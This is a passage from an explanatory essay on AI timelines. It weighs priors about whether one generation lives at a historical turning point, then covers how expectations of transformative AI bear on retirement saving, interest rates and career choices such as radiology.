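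Extrapolating the trend in task length also gives a date for AGI only if we know what task length AGI requires. Each tenfold increase in the required length takes about 3.3 more doublings, or 17 to 23 months at the essay's rates. If AGI requires projects that take a person 1,000 days rather than ten, it arrives about three to four years later, even if the trend continues perfectly. Ord also objects that nobody knows which task length corresponds to AGI.

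Sceptics may also have overreacted to past failures. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the field's early failures. A researcher who has been embarrassed once has a good reason to add years to the next forecast, and may keep adding them after progress speeds up. Nobody has tested whether this explains the recent late forecasts.

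Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, predicted powerful AI by early 2027. A critic at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance at about 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, but gave the company some credit for naming a date. Suppose Anthropic had meant a 50% chance. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the result will favour the critic's forecast by less than two to one, because the critic gave that outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic gave it 50%. If it does arrive, the result will favour Anthropic's forecast by more than eight to one.

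## How likely it is that any one generation lives at a turning point

Some critics would reject Anthropic's forecast, and many of the others above, without looking at any evidence about AI. They argue that one lifetime is a small part of history, so anyone who expects to witness the decisive change is probably wrong. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made this argument in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* (2012), after a conference of people who expected superhuman AI by 2045. He is suspicious of prophets who place the biggest event in human history within their own lifetimes, and would like to hear a futurist, for once, predict it for 2525 or 7510.

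Shermer suspects that wishful thinking is part of the reason people forecast transformative change within their own lifetimes. He also appeals to the Copernican principle, the assumption that we don't occupy a special place in the universe. That principle would count against such a forecast even if the person making it had no hopes about the result.

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer calculated how much of humanity's existence one lifetime covers. He supposed that humans will exist for 300,000 years in all, 50,000 of them still to come, and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform the world soon, will live to 100. Harari's life would then cover about 0.03% of that time. (DeBoer wrote .33%, a misplaced decimal point.) DeBoer accepts that some people must live in special times, but thinks anyone who claims to live in one needs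 extraordinary evidence.

DeBoer's own essay describes a period that is awkward for this principle. He argues that the advances of about 1830 to 1970, such as electrification, sanitation and germ theory, mattered far more than anything since. Those 140 years make up less than 0.05% of his 300,000 years. Someone who lived from 1850 to 1930 and followed his advice would have assumed they weren't living through anything remarkable, and by his own account they would have been wrong.

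### Counting years and counting people

DeBoer's percentage treats every year as equally likely to contain the great event. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) replies that this is right for asteroid strikes, which don't depend on what people are doing, but wrong for most other things. The greatest playwright in history is more likely to be alive when there are more people, and the most important invention is more likely to come when technology is advancing quickly.

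Someone who lived from 1942 to 2022 was alive for about 0.04% of human history measured in years, but about 10% of all the people born by 2022 were alive at some point during those 80 years. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117.02 billion people had been born by 2022, over roughly 200,000 years, and that 104.51 billion of them were born before 1900. The 2002 edition puts births between 1900 and 1950 at 3.39 billion, which leaves 9.12 billion since 1950. If births were spread evenly over the first half of the century, another 0.54 billion people were born between 1942 and 1950, bringing the births during this person's life to 9.66 billion. About 2.4 billion people were already alive in 1942, judging by the bureau's populations for 1900 and 1950.

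| What is counted | During the 80-year life | In all of history to 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 80 | 200,000 | 0.04% |
| Births | 9.66 billion | 117 billion | 8% |
| People alive at any point | 12 billion | 117 billion | 10% |

The share of births is about 200 times the share of years. Nobody knows the total number of births precisely. The bureau thinks its method may miss some early ones, and according to an article with the same title in Scientific American, 117 billion is far too small. But even if the true figure were twice as large, this one life would still cover about 4% of all births. All these shares leave out the future. If as many people are born after 2022 as before it, the 8% becomes 4%, and if humanity lasts for millions of years, it becomes tiny.

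Alexander prefers to count technical progress when the question is about technology. He measures economic growth in proportion to what came before, using logarithms, because going from 10 bushels of corn to 100 surely matters more than going from 10,000 to 10,100. By this measure, about 20% of all growth has happened in deBoer's lifetime. In absolute terms the share is two-thirds, since world output has roughly tripled since he was born, from $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion. A rougher calculation from productivity figures gives 15%, which Alexander adopts as his prior (the probability before looking at specific evidence) that the most exciting advance so far fell within deBoer's lifetime.

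These percentages depend on how far back the count begins. If the economy has grown 243-fold in total, which is five triplings, then one tripling is a fifth of all growth, measured in logarithms. If it has grown about 59,000-fold, which is ten triplings, the share is a tenth.

Alexander then turns to future advances. The economist Robin Hanson defines the singularity as an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which makes it transformative in the sense used here. Because there have been two such changes, Alexander doubles his 15% to get a chance of about 30% that another comes within a lifetime. Two events are a weak basis for a rate, and his estimate assumes that such changes come in proportion to technical progress. If we count years instead, two changes in the roughly 10,000 years since farming began give an 80-year life a chance of only about 1.6%. I wouldn't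 trust either figure very far, but even 1.6% is forty times the share of history that the life covers.

### Newton and Lucretius on the pace of invention

People were drawing conclusions from the pace of invention long before anyone measured economic growth. In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius asked in *Of the Nature of Things* why, if the world had always existed, no poets had sung of anything before the wars at Thebes and Troy. He concluded that the world was young, which would also explain why people were still improving the arts and adding new devices to ships.

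Isaac Newton reasoned in much the same way in March 1725, when he was 82 and recovering from gout. According to John Conduitt's record, which The Newton Project has transcribed, Newton pointed out that people had discovered writing, printing and the compass needle within recorded history. He thought this couldn't have happened if the world were eternal, so humans must be fairly new to the Earth. He also suspected that a comet would eventually fall into the sun and heat it enough to burn up all animal life, perhaps after five or six more orbits. At 574 years an orbit, that would take around 3,000 years.

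Both men correctly noticed that most of the inventions they knew of were recent. They concluded from this that humanity was young, but people had existed for about 200,000 years and had begun to invent things much faster. Newton died only decades before the Industrial Revolution. Their mistake is a reason to doubt that invention proceeds at a steady pace, which deBoer implicitly assumes in his percentage. It doesn't show that people who believe they live in special times are usually right, and two famous writers are too small a sample to show how common either error was.

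### The most influential people who will ever live

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues more carefully about a bolder claim. He asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, say the top million. By influence he means how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later.

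MacAskill sets the prior by treating each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so if we know nothing else about a Scot, we should put the chance that they are among the country's hundred funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. By the same reasoning, if 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If humanity settles other star systems and a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in a million trillion.

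A claim can be believable even if its prior probability is tiny. The chance of dealing any particular order of 52 cards is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe the order we see. But if the cards come out perfectly sorted by suit and number, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks we should be similarly suspicious if we seem to be living at the most influential time ever, because bad reasoning is a good alternative explanation. Events around us are more vivid than those of the distant past or future. He cites Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, who called the chance to unify the country "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

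MacAskill measures evidence by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a prior of one in 100 million to 10% requires a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance provides a factor of about three. He doubts that informal arguments about AI or extinction provide much stronger evidence than such a trial.

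His other argument is that people's influence has grown as they have learned more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have had little idea how to help people in the distant future. Our descendants will probably know far more than we do, so they should be able to do more good with the same resources.

MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual. Everybody lives on one planet, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. If it grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He therefore thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but sees no strong reason to think they are alive today.

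Even if he is right, a generation could easily see a transformative change. Only a few people can be the most influential ever, but there is no such limit on how many generations live through an upheaval. A Manchester weaver in 1800 lived through the Industrial Revolution without having much power over the distant future. So one in 100 million is the wrong prior for someone who wants to know whether a change on that scale will happen during their working life.

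In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) argues that the prior is also too low for MacAskill's own question. MacAskill assumes an enormous future population, but many people who consider this century decisive do so because humanity might not survive it. Suppose humanity has a one in ten chance of dying out with the 7.7 billion people now alive. If it does, one in 7,700 of them is among the million most influential people living now or in the future. Multiplying by the 10% chance gives an overall probability of one in 77,000, even if the probability is zero in every other case. That is still small, but it is more than ten trillion times the prior of one in a million trillion.

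Mogensen also finds a tension between MacAskill's two arguments. To show that influence has been growing, MacAskill claims that we are more influential than everyone before us, but that would also be unlikely if we were a random draw from history.

### Giving early times more weight

Toby Ord objected to the prior when MacAskill published an earlier version of the argument online. He thinks it should not be spread evenly over the whole future, because some decisive events, such as extinction, rule out later ones. So even if the chance is the same in every century that humanity reaches, such an event is more likely to come early than late.

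We don't know the chance per century, but we can estimate it with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every chance from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible at the start, and something has failed to happen in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). Ord prefers a variant that uses the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on chances close to 0 or 1 and gives 1/(2*n* + 2).

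Humanity has gone about 2,500 periods of 80 years without such an event, so the chance of one in the next 80 years is 0.04% by Laplace's rule and 0.02% by Ord's. If we instead count in blocks of 9.66 billion births, the number during the 80-year life above, only about 12 blocks have passed, which gives 7% by Laplace's rule and 4% by Ord's. Ord thinks counting people is better, and his own rough figures for a century were 5% and 2.5%.

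MacAskill replies that the answer depends too much on where the count begins, and that very early humans using the method would have concluded that they were quite likely to be the most influential people ever. The method can also produce contradictions. Laplace's rule gives any event a 50% chance in the first period, so three mutually exclusive events would have a combined chance of 150%. Ord would adjust the starting chance for each event to avoid this. MacAskill agrees that early people are more likely to be influential, but wants to treat that as evidence rather than build it into the prior.

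Ord's reasoning works best for events that happen only once. Transformative change can happen more than once, as it did when the industrial revolution followed the agricultural one. For repeatable changes, a rate based on past cases, like Alexander's, makes more sense, even though there are few cases to count.

### How much proof a forecast needs

Holden Karnofsky had claimed a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he accepts that a forecast of enormous change has to overcome a low prior, and tries to estimate it. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human, so if the future is as long as the past, the prior chance that any one century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

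Karnofsky then considers what is already unusual about this century, leaving aside the details of AI research. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and science may have advanced more in the last five centuries than in all earlier ones. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance of it happening in any given one of them. This narrows the gap, but the figure is still less than a hundredth of his own estimate.

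In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the probability of AGI by various dates, using almost no information about how well the research was going. He relied on how long people had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded yet. Karnofsky reports his central estimates as 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%), 13% by 2060 (3–25%) and 20% by 2100 (5–35%).

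The method extends Laplace's rule. If people began trying in 1956 and had not succeeded by 2021, the plain rule gives a 19% chance of success in the next 15 years. But it also implies an absurd 50% chance of success in the first year. Assuming a first-year chance of 1 in 300 instead gives about 4% by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson measured "trials" in years, researchers' time, and computing power. The last two had been growing quickly, so the years ahead would contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

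Davidson's 8% estimate was a starting point in 2021, and he deliberately left out the test results and trends that forecasters now argue about. It is too old and uses too little evidence to serve as a forecast today, but it still shows that someone who knew almost nothing about AI could reasonably give a child born in 2021 about a one in five chance of seeing AGI by the end of the century.

### What a low prior can and cannot do

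The lower a forecaster's prior probability that their generation lives at a turning point, the more evidence they need to believe that it does. To update the prior, we convert it into odds, multiply by the Bayes factor and convert the result back into a probability. A prior of 8% is odds of 8 to 92. With a Bayes factor of 10, the odds become 80 to 92, or a probability of about 47%.

| Prior | After a Bayes factor of 10 | After 100 | After 10,000 |
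|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (share of births) | 47% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.04% (share of years) | 0.4% | 4% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill's smaller future) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

When the evidence is moderate, the estimated probability of living at a turning point depends largely on the choice of prior. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still arrive at 4% and 90% if the first bases the prior on a count of years and the second on a count of births.

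The prior hardly matters when the evidence is very strong. Alexander gives the example of being born in Los Angeles, which is true of only about 0.05% of people. Someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward window should disregard that number, because hardly anyone born elsewhere would see the sign.

Arguments that a transformative change is close are much less reliable than that, because people such as Good and Minsky in the 1960s have found similar arguments convincing when no such change was coming soon. If one generation in ten would be mistakenly persuaded by such arguments, their Bayes factor can't be more than ten, which would raise the 0.04% prior to at most 0.4%. Seeing a machine already doing most people's jobs would be a different kind of evidence, strong enough that the number of centuries without one would no longer matter.

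## Saving and spending when people expect the change in their lifetime

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter". Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (2026) explains that Musk expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and humanoid robots eventually to outnumber people. He thinks everyone will then be able to have whatever they want, with or without savings. If he is right, a 30-year-old who pays into a pension is giving up holidays and a bigger flat for nothing, but one who takes his advice will reach 65 without the savings they need if he is wrong.

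Musk admits he is more optimistic than most people. But someone who thinks his vision has only a small chance of coming true might still wonder whether to save a little less. Economists have a standard way to calculate how much less.

### How the chance of a change affects saving

In the life-cycle model, people save to spread their spending over the years they expect to live. Someone who has done this as well as possible can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to the next. If there is some chance each year that savings will stop mattering, this condition is

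*u*′(*c*ₜ) = β(1 + *r*)(1 − *q*) *u*′(*c*ₜ₊₁)

Here *c*ₜ is spending this year and *c*ₜ₊₁ is spending next year. Marginal utility, *u*′(*c*), is the benefit of one more dollar to someone who spends *c*. It falls as spending rises, so an extra dollar does more for a student than for a surgeon. The factor β measures patience, and a value of 0.97 means that a benefit next year counts for 3% less than the same benefit now. The return on savings after inflation is *r*, and *q* is the yearly chance that savings stop mattering. The left side of the equation is the benefit of spending a dollar today, and the right side is the benefit of saving it, which shrinks as *q* grows.

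Suppose that *u*′(*c*) is 1/*c*, so that someone who spends twice as much gets half the benefit from an extra dollar. Spending should then be multiplied each year by β(1 + *r*)(1 − *q*). With a β of 0.97 and a 4% return, someone who sees no chance of a change would increase their spending by about 0.9% a year, and would spend 36% more at 65 than at 30. At a *q* of 1%, spending would stay almost level. At 5% it would shrink by about 4% a year, so someone who lived well when young would be poor in old age if the change didn't come, spending 77% less at 65 than at 30.

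If the change has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, its median date is 69 years away, compared with about 14 years at 5%. Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. That would imply a yearly chance of nearly 6% if the chance were constant and money lost its use as soon as the technology arrived, though Ord doesn't claim this.

### Extinction, abundance and lost wages

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, use "doom" for human extinction and "bliss" for growth so fast that nobody lacks anything. An extra dollar of savings is useless in either case, so the chances of both add to *q*. Someone who expects a 2% yearly chance of doom and a 3% yearly chance of bliss should save the same amount as someone who expects a 5% yearly chance of doom alone, although they may feel very differently about the future.

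Ordinary growth also weakens the reason to save. If someone expects to be spending twice as much in 20 years, and the marginal utility of consumption *c* is 1/*c*, an extra dollar then will bring half the benefit it brings today.

A technology that can do most jobs may not make most workers richer. If wages collapse while owners of capital, such as company shares and machines, keep their income, savings become more valuable. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a future in which AI moves income from workers to the people who control AI systems. In the model, households that are wealthier when the technology is invented control more automated labour, so households have a reason to build up wealth beforehand.

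People who can't tell which of these futures is coming may have good reason to save more. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 this year, plans only one year ahead, values both years equally and earns no interest on savings. Marginal utility is again 1/*c*.

| Next year's wage | Best choice this year |
|---|---|
| $60,000 | Save nothing |
| Certain to be $20,000 | Save $20,000 |
| Certain to be $100,000 | Borrow $20,000 |
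| 50% chance of $20,000, 50% chance of $100,000 | Save about $11,000 |

In the last row, the average wage next year is still $60,000, but the worker saves because extra money would help much more after a pay cut than after a rise. Musk's advice depends on the abundance reaching everyone. A worker who expects AI to make the world richer but isn't sure of getting a share should save more, which is the opposite of what he recommends.

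Some people want to buy shares in AI companies as insurance. In an online discussion of retirement saving, a computer science student planned to do this as soon as there was money to save, as protection against losing work to machines. Such shares may not be reliable insurance. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that faster growth could raise companies' future profits but also raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would also lower share prices.

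Others expect the returns to be so large that hardly anything is worth buying now. In another online exchange, one person argued that money invested before growth takes off might determine someone's share of the resources beyond Earth for millions of years. Someone replied that this would be true only if the largest owners were strong enough to shut billions of people out permanently, but not strong enough to take the small investors' shares as well. In most futures outside that narrow range, investing an extra $7,500 instead of spending it on a trip to Italy would make no measurable difference.

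### The cost of using the wrong chance

Small differences in *q* have a large effect over a working life. If the yearly chance is 5%, there is a 17% chance (0.95³⁵) that savings will still matter after 35 years, compared with 70% if the yearly chance is 1%.

The engineer David Denkenberger proposed a simple rule for people who take an early change seriously. They estimate the chance that it won't have happened by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year for 35 years, at a 4% return after inflation, would get these results if the change never came:

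| Yearly chance the saver assumes | Saved each year | Savings at retirement | Yearly income from a 4% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $737,000 | $29,500 |
| 1% | $7,000 | $518,000 | $20,700 |
| 5% | $1,700 | $122,000 | $4,900 |

If the right figure is 1% but the saver uses 5%, they have a 70% chance of retiring into a world where money still matters, with $396,000 less than the rule would have provided at 1%. Someone who makes the opposite mistake saves about $5,400 a year too much by the same rule. That is a real loss, especially if the change comes early and nobody survives it, but it is easier to correct. Someone who has saved too much by 55 can start spending the money, but someone who has saved too little can't get the lost growth back, because $10,000 saved at 30 grows to $39,500 by 65, while the same amount saved at 55 grows to only $14,800.

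Savers can revise their plans over time. At 50, a saver who still believes the change has a 5% chance of arriving each year has only 15 years left until retirement, so the chance that savings will matter has risen to 46%, and the rule recommends saving $4,600 a year. Recalculating every year produces $273,000 by 65, more than twice as much as the original plan but only 37% of the full $737,000, because most of the saving comes late.

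### How far to cut back

Denkenberger offers the rule as a rough guide and says people who want to be just as confident of not running out of money should probably save somewhat more. How much more depends on how badly they want to avoid being poor in old age.

The table below compares the rule with the best choices of two people, a moderate saver and a cautious saver, who each earn $60,000 a year and would save $10,000 of it if no change were possible. The calculation assumes that working life is one period and retirement another, with no income in retirement except savings. Halving their spending would double the benefit of an extra dollar for the moderate saver and make it eight times as large for the cautious saver.

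| Yearly chance of the change | Denkenberger's rule | Moderate saver | Cautious saver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7,000 | $7,400 | $9,100 |
| 5% | $1,700 | $1,900 | $5,900 |

The rule suits the moderate saver quite well. But at a 5% yearly chance, the cautious saver should put away about three and a half times as much as the rule recommends. A generous state pension would reduce this gap, since retiring with few savings would be less disastrous.

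The rule also treats every transformative change as one that makes savings useless. If savings kept their value in a third of the cases where the change came, they would have a 44% chance of mattering at retirement, even with a 5% yearly chance of the change. If wages had also collapsed, the savings could be worth more to their owner than in a world without AI. Denkenberger makes exceptions for people who expect to lose their jobs soon, who he thinks should save more, and for people whose employers match their contributions generously. A dollar-for-dollar match doubles what a worker gets in retirement for the same sacrifice now.

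Savings are also useful long before retirement, such as for paying the rent after losing a job. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, only 55% of American adults told the Federal Reserve they had saved enough to cover three months' expenses, down from 59% in 2021. Fewer than half could cover a bill of $2,000 or more from their savings. People may need an emergency fund next year, and even a 5% yearly chance of the change hardly reduces the fund's value over so short a time.

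### Planning for the worlds where it matters

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, thinks AI could seriously change society within two to five years. He plans his work with this in mind, but he still saves for retirement and books dance performances a year or more ahead. If AI becomes extremely capable, he expects the result to be either very good or very bad, and doubts that his savings would make much difference either way. They would matter most if AI turned out to be no more transformative than the internet, so he plans his private life for that case.

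Kaufman and Denkenberger both think that savings matter mainly if the change doesn't come, but Denkenberger concludes that people should save less, while Kaufman carries on saving. They differ because Kaufman's argument leaves out the spending that people give up today when they pay into a pension. Savers give up that spending whether or not the change comes, and if everyone dies in five years, they never get to use the money they put away.

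His argument is therefore most convincing for choices that cost little today, such as which retirement fund to use. It is less convincing for how much to save, because the probability of a change still matters to that decision. Even so, having spent less would be easier to bear if the change turned out well. Denkenberger notes that the things people hope to do before they die would probably become cheaper and easier in that case, so a saver who skipped the trip to Italy could go later.

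Kaufman makes some exceptions. He is wary of tying up money for a long time, even at a good return, and thinks installing solar panels may have been a mistake because it used money he could have kept available. A pension can also tie up money, though often less than people assume. Some American retirement accounts, for example, let savers withdraw their own contributions early without paying tax on them.

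A few people have acted on the expectation that the change will come soon. In the summer of 2022, an AI safety researcher said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Even so, his colleagues hadn't opted out completely. A person with an Australian retirement fund later regretted every payment into it after seeing how fast new AI models were improving. Others in the same discussion said they were still contributing. All of these people follow AI risk closely, so their choices are very weak evidence of what most households do.

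### Nuclear war and the end of the world

Long before modern AI, people had reason to wonder whether their savings would ever be useful. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod proposed that Americans planned for a shorter future and saved less when they saw a greater threat of nuclear war. He tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of postwar US saving. National figures can't show whether the people who were afraid were the ones who saved less, and many other things that affect saving changed over those decades.

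Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, compared individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990, which asked people how likely they thought nuclear war was and about their saving. People who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than running them down. They also tended to report less favourable changes in their saving and to plan to save less relative to what they were already saving.

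These relationships remained after Russett and Slemrod allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. That makes it less likely that, for example, gloomy people both worried more and saved less. It doesn't rule out every such explanation, because the surveys didn't test whether changing someone's fear of war would change their saving. But the life-cycle model predicts a relationship in this direction, and Russett and Slemrod say it broadly agrees with comparisons over time and between countries.

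Fear of war probably affected saving much less than people's stated beliefs would suggest. Russett and Slemrod cite Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. A 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year, which leaves less than a 9% chance of avoiding war for 35 years. By Denkenberger's rule, these people should have cut their retirement saving by more than 90% if they expected a world war to make their savings useless, but half of the country plainly didn't do that.

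Many of the people who told the pollster they expected a world war may have thought they would survive it and still need money. Others may have given the pollster a number without using it to plan. If so, they were lucky, because the war didn't come, and anyone who had stopped saving in expectation of it would have been poorer for the rest of their life.

Offering people real money is a better way to find out whether they believe what they say than asking them. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered members of a religious group that expected the world to end on 21 May 2011 prizes of varying sizes, payable either before or after that date. Suppose someone would rather have $10 before the date than $200 after it. If the short wait doesn't bother them, they must think there is less than a 5% chance that the $200 will be of any use. The members' choices suggested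 that their beliefs were sincere and extreme, and that changing the size of the prizes did little to alter those beliefs.

So people can act on a belief that money will soon be useless, even when they lose something by doing so. But these believers expected the end on one particular day. Someone who sees a 5% chance of a transformative change each year has a harder decision, because money will probably still matter next year and might matter for decades.

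Researchers could run a similar experiment about AI by offering people a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum in 15 years, then comparing those who expect transformative AI by then with those who don't. If the first group wanted much more than the second to wait, they would probably be expecting catastrophe or great abundance. If they accepted less, they might be worried about losing their wages.

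### Interest rates and the expected date

If enough people saved less because they expected a transformative change, interest rates would rise, because borrowers would be competing for fewer savings and would have to offer lenders more. In the life-cycle formula, someone who is content with a 4% return when *q* is zero needs about 9.5% when *q* is 5%, because 1.04/0.95 is about 1.095.

Chow and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate what investors believe about AI. They consider two outcomes, that AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or that it causes human extinction. Either prospect should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

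They also checked whether higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. Inflation-linked bonds give a direct measure of real rates, and the researchers compared these rates with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. They caution that this is only a correlation and that the data points aren't independent, since two 20-year periods that start a year apart share 19 years. However, they found a similar link when they used professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and when they looked at changes in expected growth caused by new patents.

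In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or they were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Low interest rates are better evidence against confidence in an early change than against a modest chance of one. The table below shows the real interest rate on a 30-year loan, depending on how likely lenders think a change in 20 years is. It uses the life-cycle formula with marginal utility of 1/*c* and a β of 0.99, and assumes that spending otherwise grows by 2% a year. In the growth case, spending grows by 30% a year after year 20. In the extinction case, everyone dies before the loan is due.

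| Chance of the change in year 20 | Rate if it brings 30% growth | Rate if it brings extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 11.7% | Nobody would lend at any rate |

A 10% chance of transformative AI raises long-term interest rates by only about 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for the effect of government borrowing or an ageing population. Low long-term rates are therefore a reason to doubt that investors expect transformative AI soon, but they don't show that investors have ruled it out.

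The link between growth and interest rates also depends on what there is to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can give people more of what they already have, or things that no amount of money could buy before. If people expected AI to produce a treatment that added 20 healthy years to their lives, they might save hard to afford it, and interest rates could stay low.

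Others doubt that expecting extinction would raise interest rates. One reader of the original post argued that people facing likely disaster tend to plan for the cases in which they survive, much as a losing card player plays as though the cards they need are still to come. This is close to Kaufman's reasoning. If most people think like him, they will keep saving even if they believe the end is near, and low interest rates will be weak evidence of what they expect.

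The prospect of lost wages can push interest rates down or up. Workers who are merely unsure about their future pay will save more, as in the earlier example, which lowers rates. But in Maresca's model, where wealth determines who gets the income from AI, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. Owners of capital in the model accept a lower ordinary return because it also gives them a claim on AI labour. People who lend money instead of buying capital presumably give up that claim and want a high interest rate in exchange. Rates could therefore be high even while households save as much as they can.

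Interest rates have fallen after major AI releases, whereas a growing expectation of doom or bliss would have raised them. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields, the yearly returns investors get at current prices, around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when AI companies released major new models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still down 15 trading days later. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell similarly. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors came to expect slower growth, a smaller chance of doom or bliss, or both.

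If the chance of doom or bliss explained the whole fall in yields, investors' estimate of that chance in any given year would have dropped by about 0.13 percentage points with each release, or about two points over fifteen releases. Unless other news raised the estimate between releases, investors would have had to start 2023 believing the yearly chance was at least 2%, or about even odds within 35 years. That seems too high for bond investors at the time, so lower expected growth or something unrelated to AI is a more plausible explanation. Several releases also came close together, including three between 3 November and 6 December 2023, so a single piece of economic news could have affected yields around all of them.

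Yields might also have fallen because people worried about their wages and saved more. Andrews and Farboodi found that greater uncertainty about growth didn't explain the fall, but their calculation treats the whole economy as one average consumer. It therefore can't capture a future in which people become richer on average but most workers become poorer, a prospect that would give those workers good reason to start saving now.

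## Education, careers and children

Students, like savers, give up money now in the hope of a return later. They forgo years of pay to train for a better job, and they lose if that job disappears before they can do it. A wrong forecast of when the technology will arrive can do more damage to a career than to a pension, because a saver can change plans every month but a student who has trained for five years in one profession can't exchange those years for training in another.

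### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage objected.

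Gans separates Hinton's prediction about how well software would read images from his advice, which also assumed that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. That assumption doesn't follow from the prediction. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. More recently he admitted he had been "way early", according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026). He hadn't expected cheaper and faster scans to make doctors order more of them, and he had underestimated how much else radiologists do, such as discussing treatment with patients. He still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans.

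An American who started medical school in 2016 would have spent four years there and another five or six in specialist training, qualifying as a radiologist in 2025 or 2026. Even with the longer deadline in Hinton's forecast, machines would have overtaken this student at about the time they started earning a full salary. But the new radiologist would have had plenty of jobs to choose from. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a job board that had about 4,333 openings in March 2026, which took 130 days to fill on average, and a survey that put average pay in 2025 at $571,000.

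The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the decade after Hinton's advice, while caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55%, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Insurance rules protect the job, because the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

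Radiology may still be a risky choice for someone who starts medical school in 2026 and qualifies in 2036. Rules can change, and software that reads nearly every scan could eventually reduce the work faster than extra scans add to it. But a student who followed Hinton's advice in 2016 gave up a well-paid career because of a predicted date that turned out to be too early.

### How many students changed their minds

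Some students took the warning seriously. In March 2018, Gong, Nugent and colleagues surveyed students at all 17 Canadian medical schools and got 322 replies (*Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty*, 2019). Among those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first, anxiety about AI kept one in six from considering it. Nearly half of those who still ranked it first said AI made them anxious about the choice.

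A survey of students at 32 American medical schools, *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology*, found almost the same effect. Of its 463 respondents, 21.4% would have ranked radiology first without AI, but only 17.7% did so once they took AI into account, according to Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology*.

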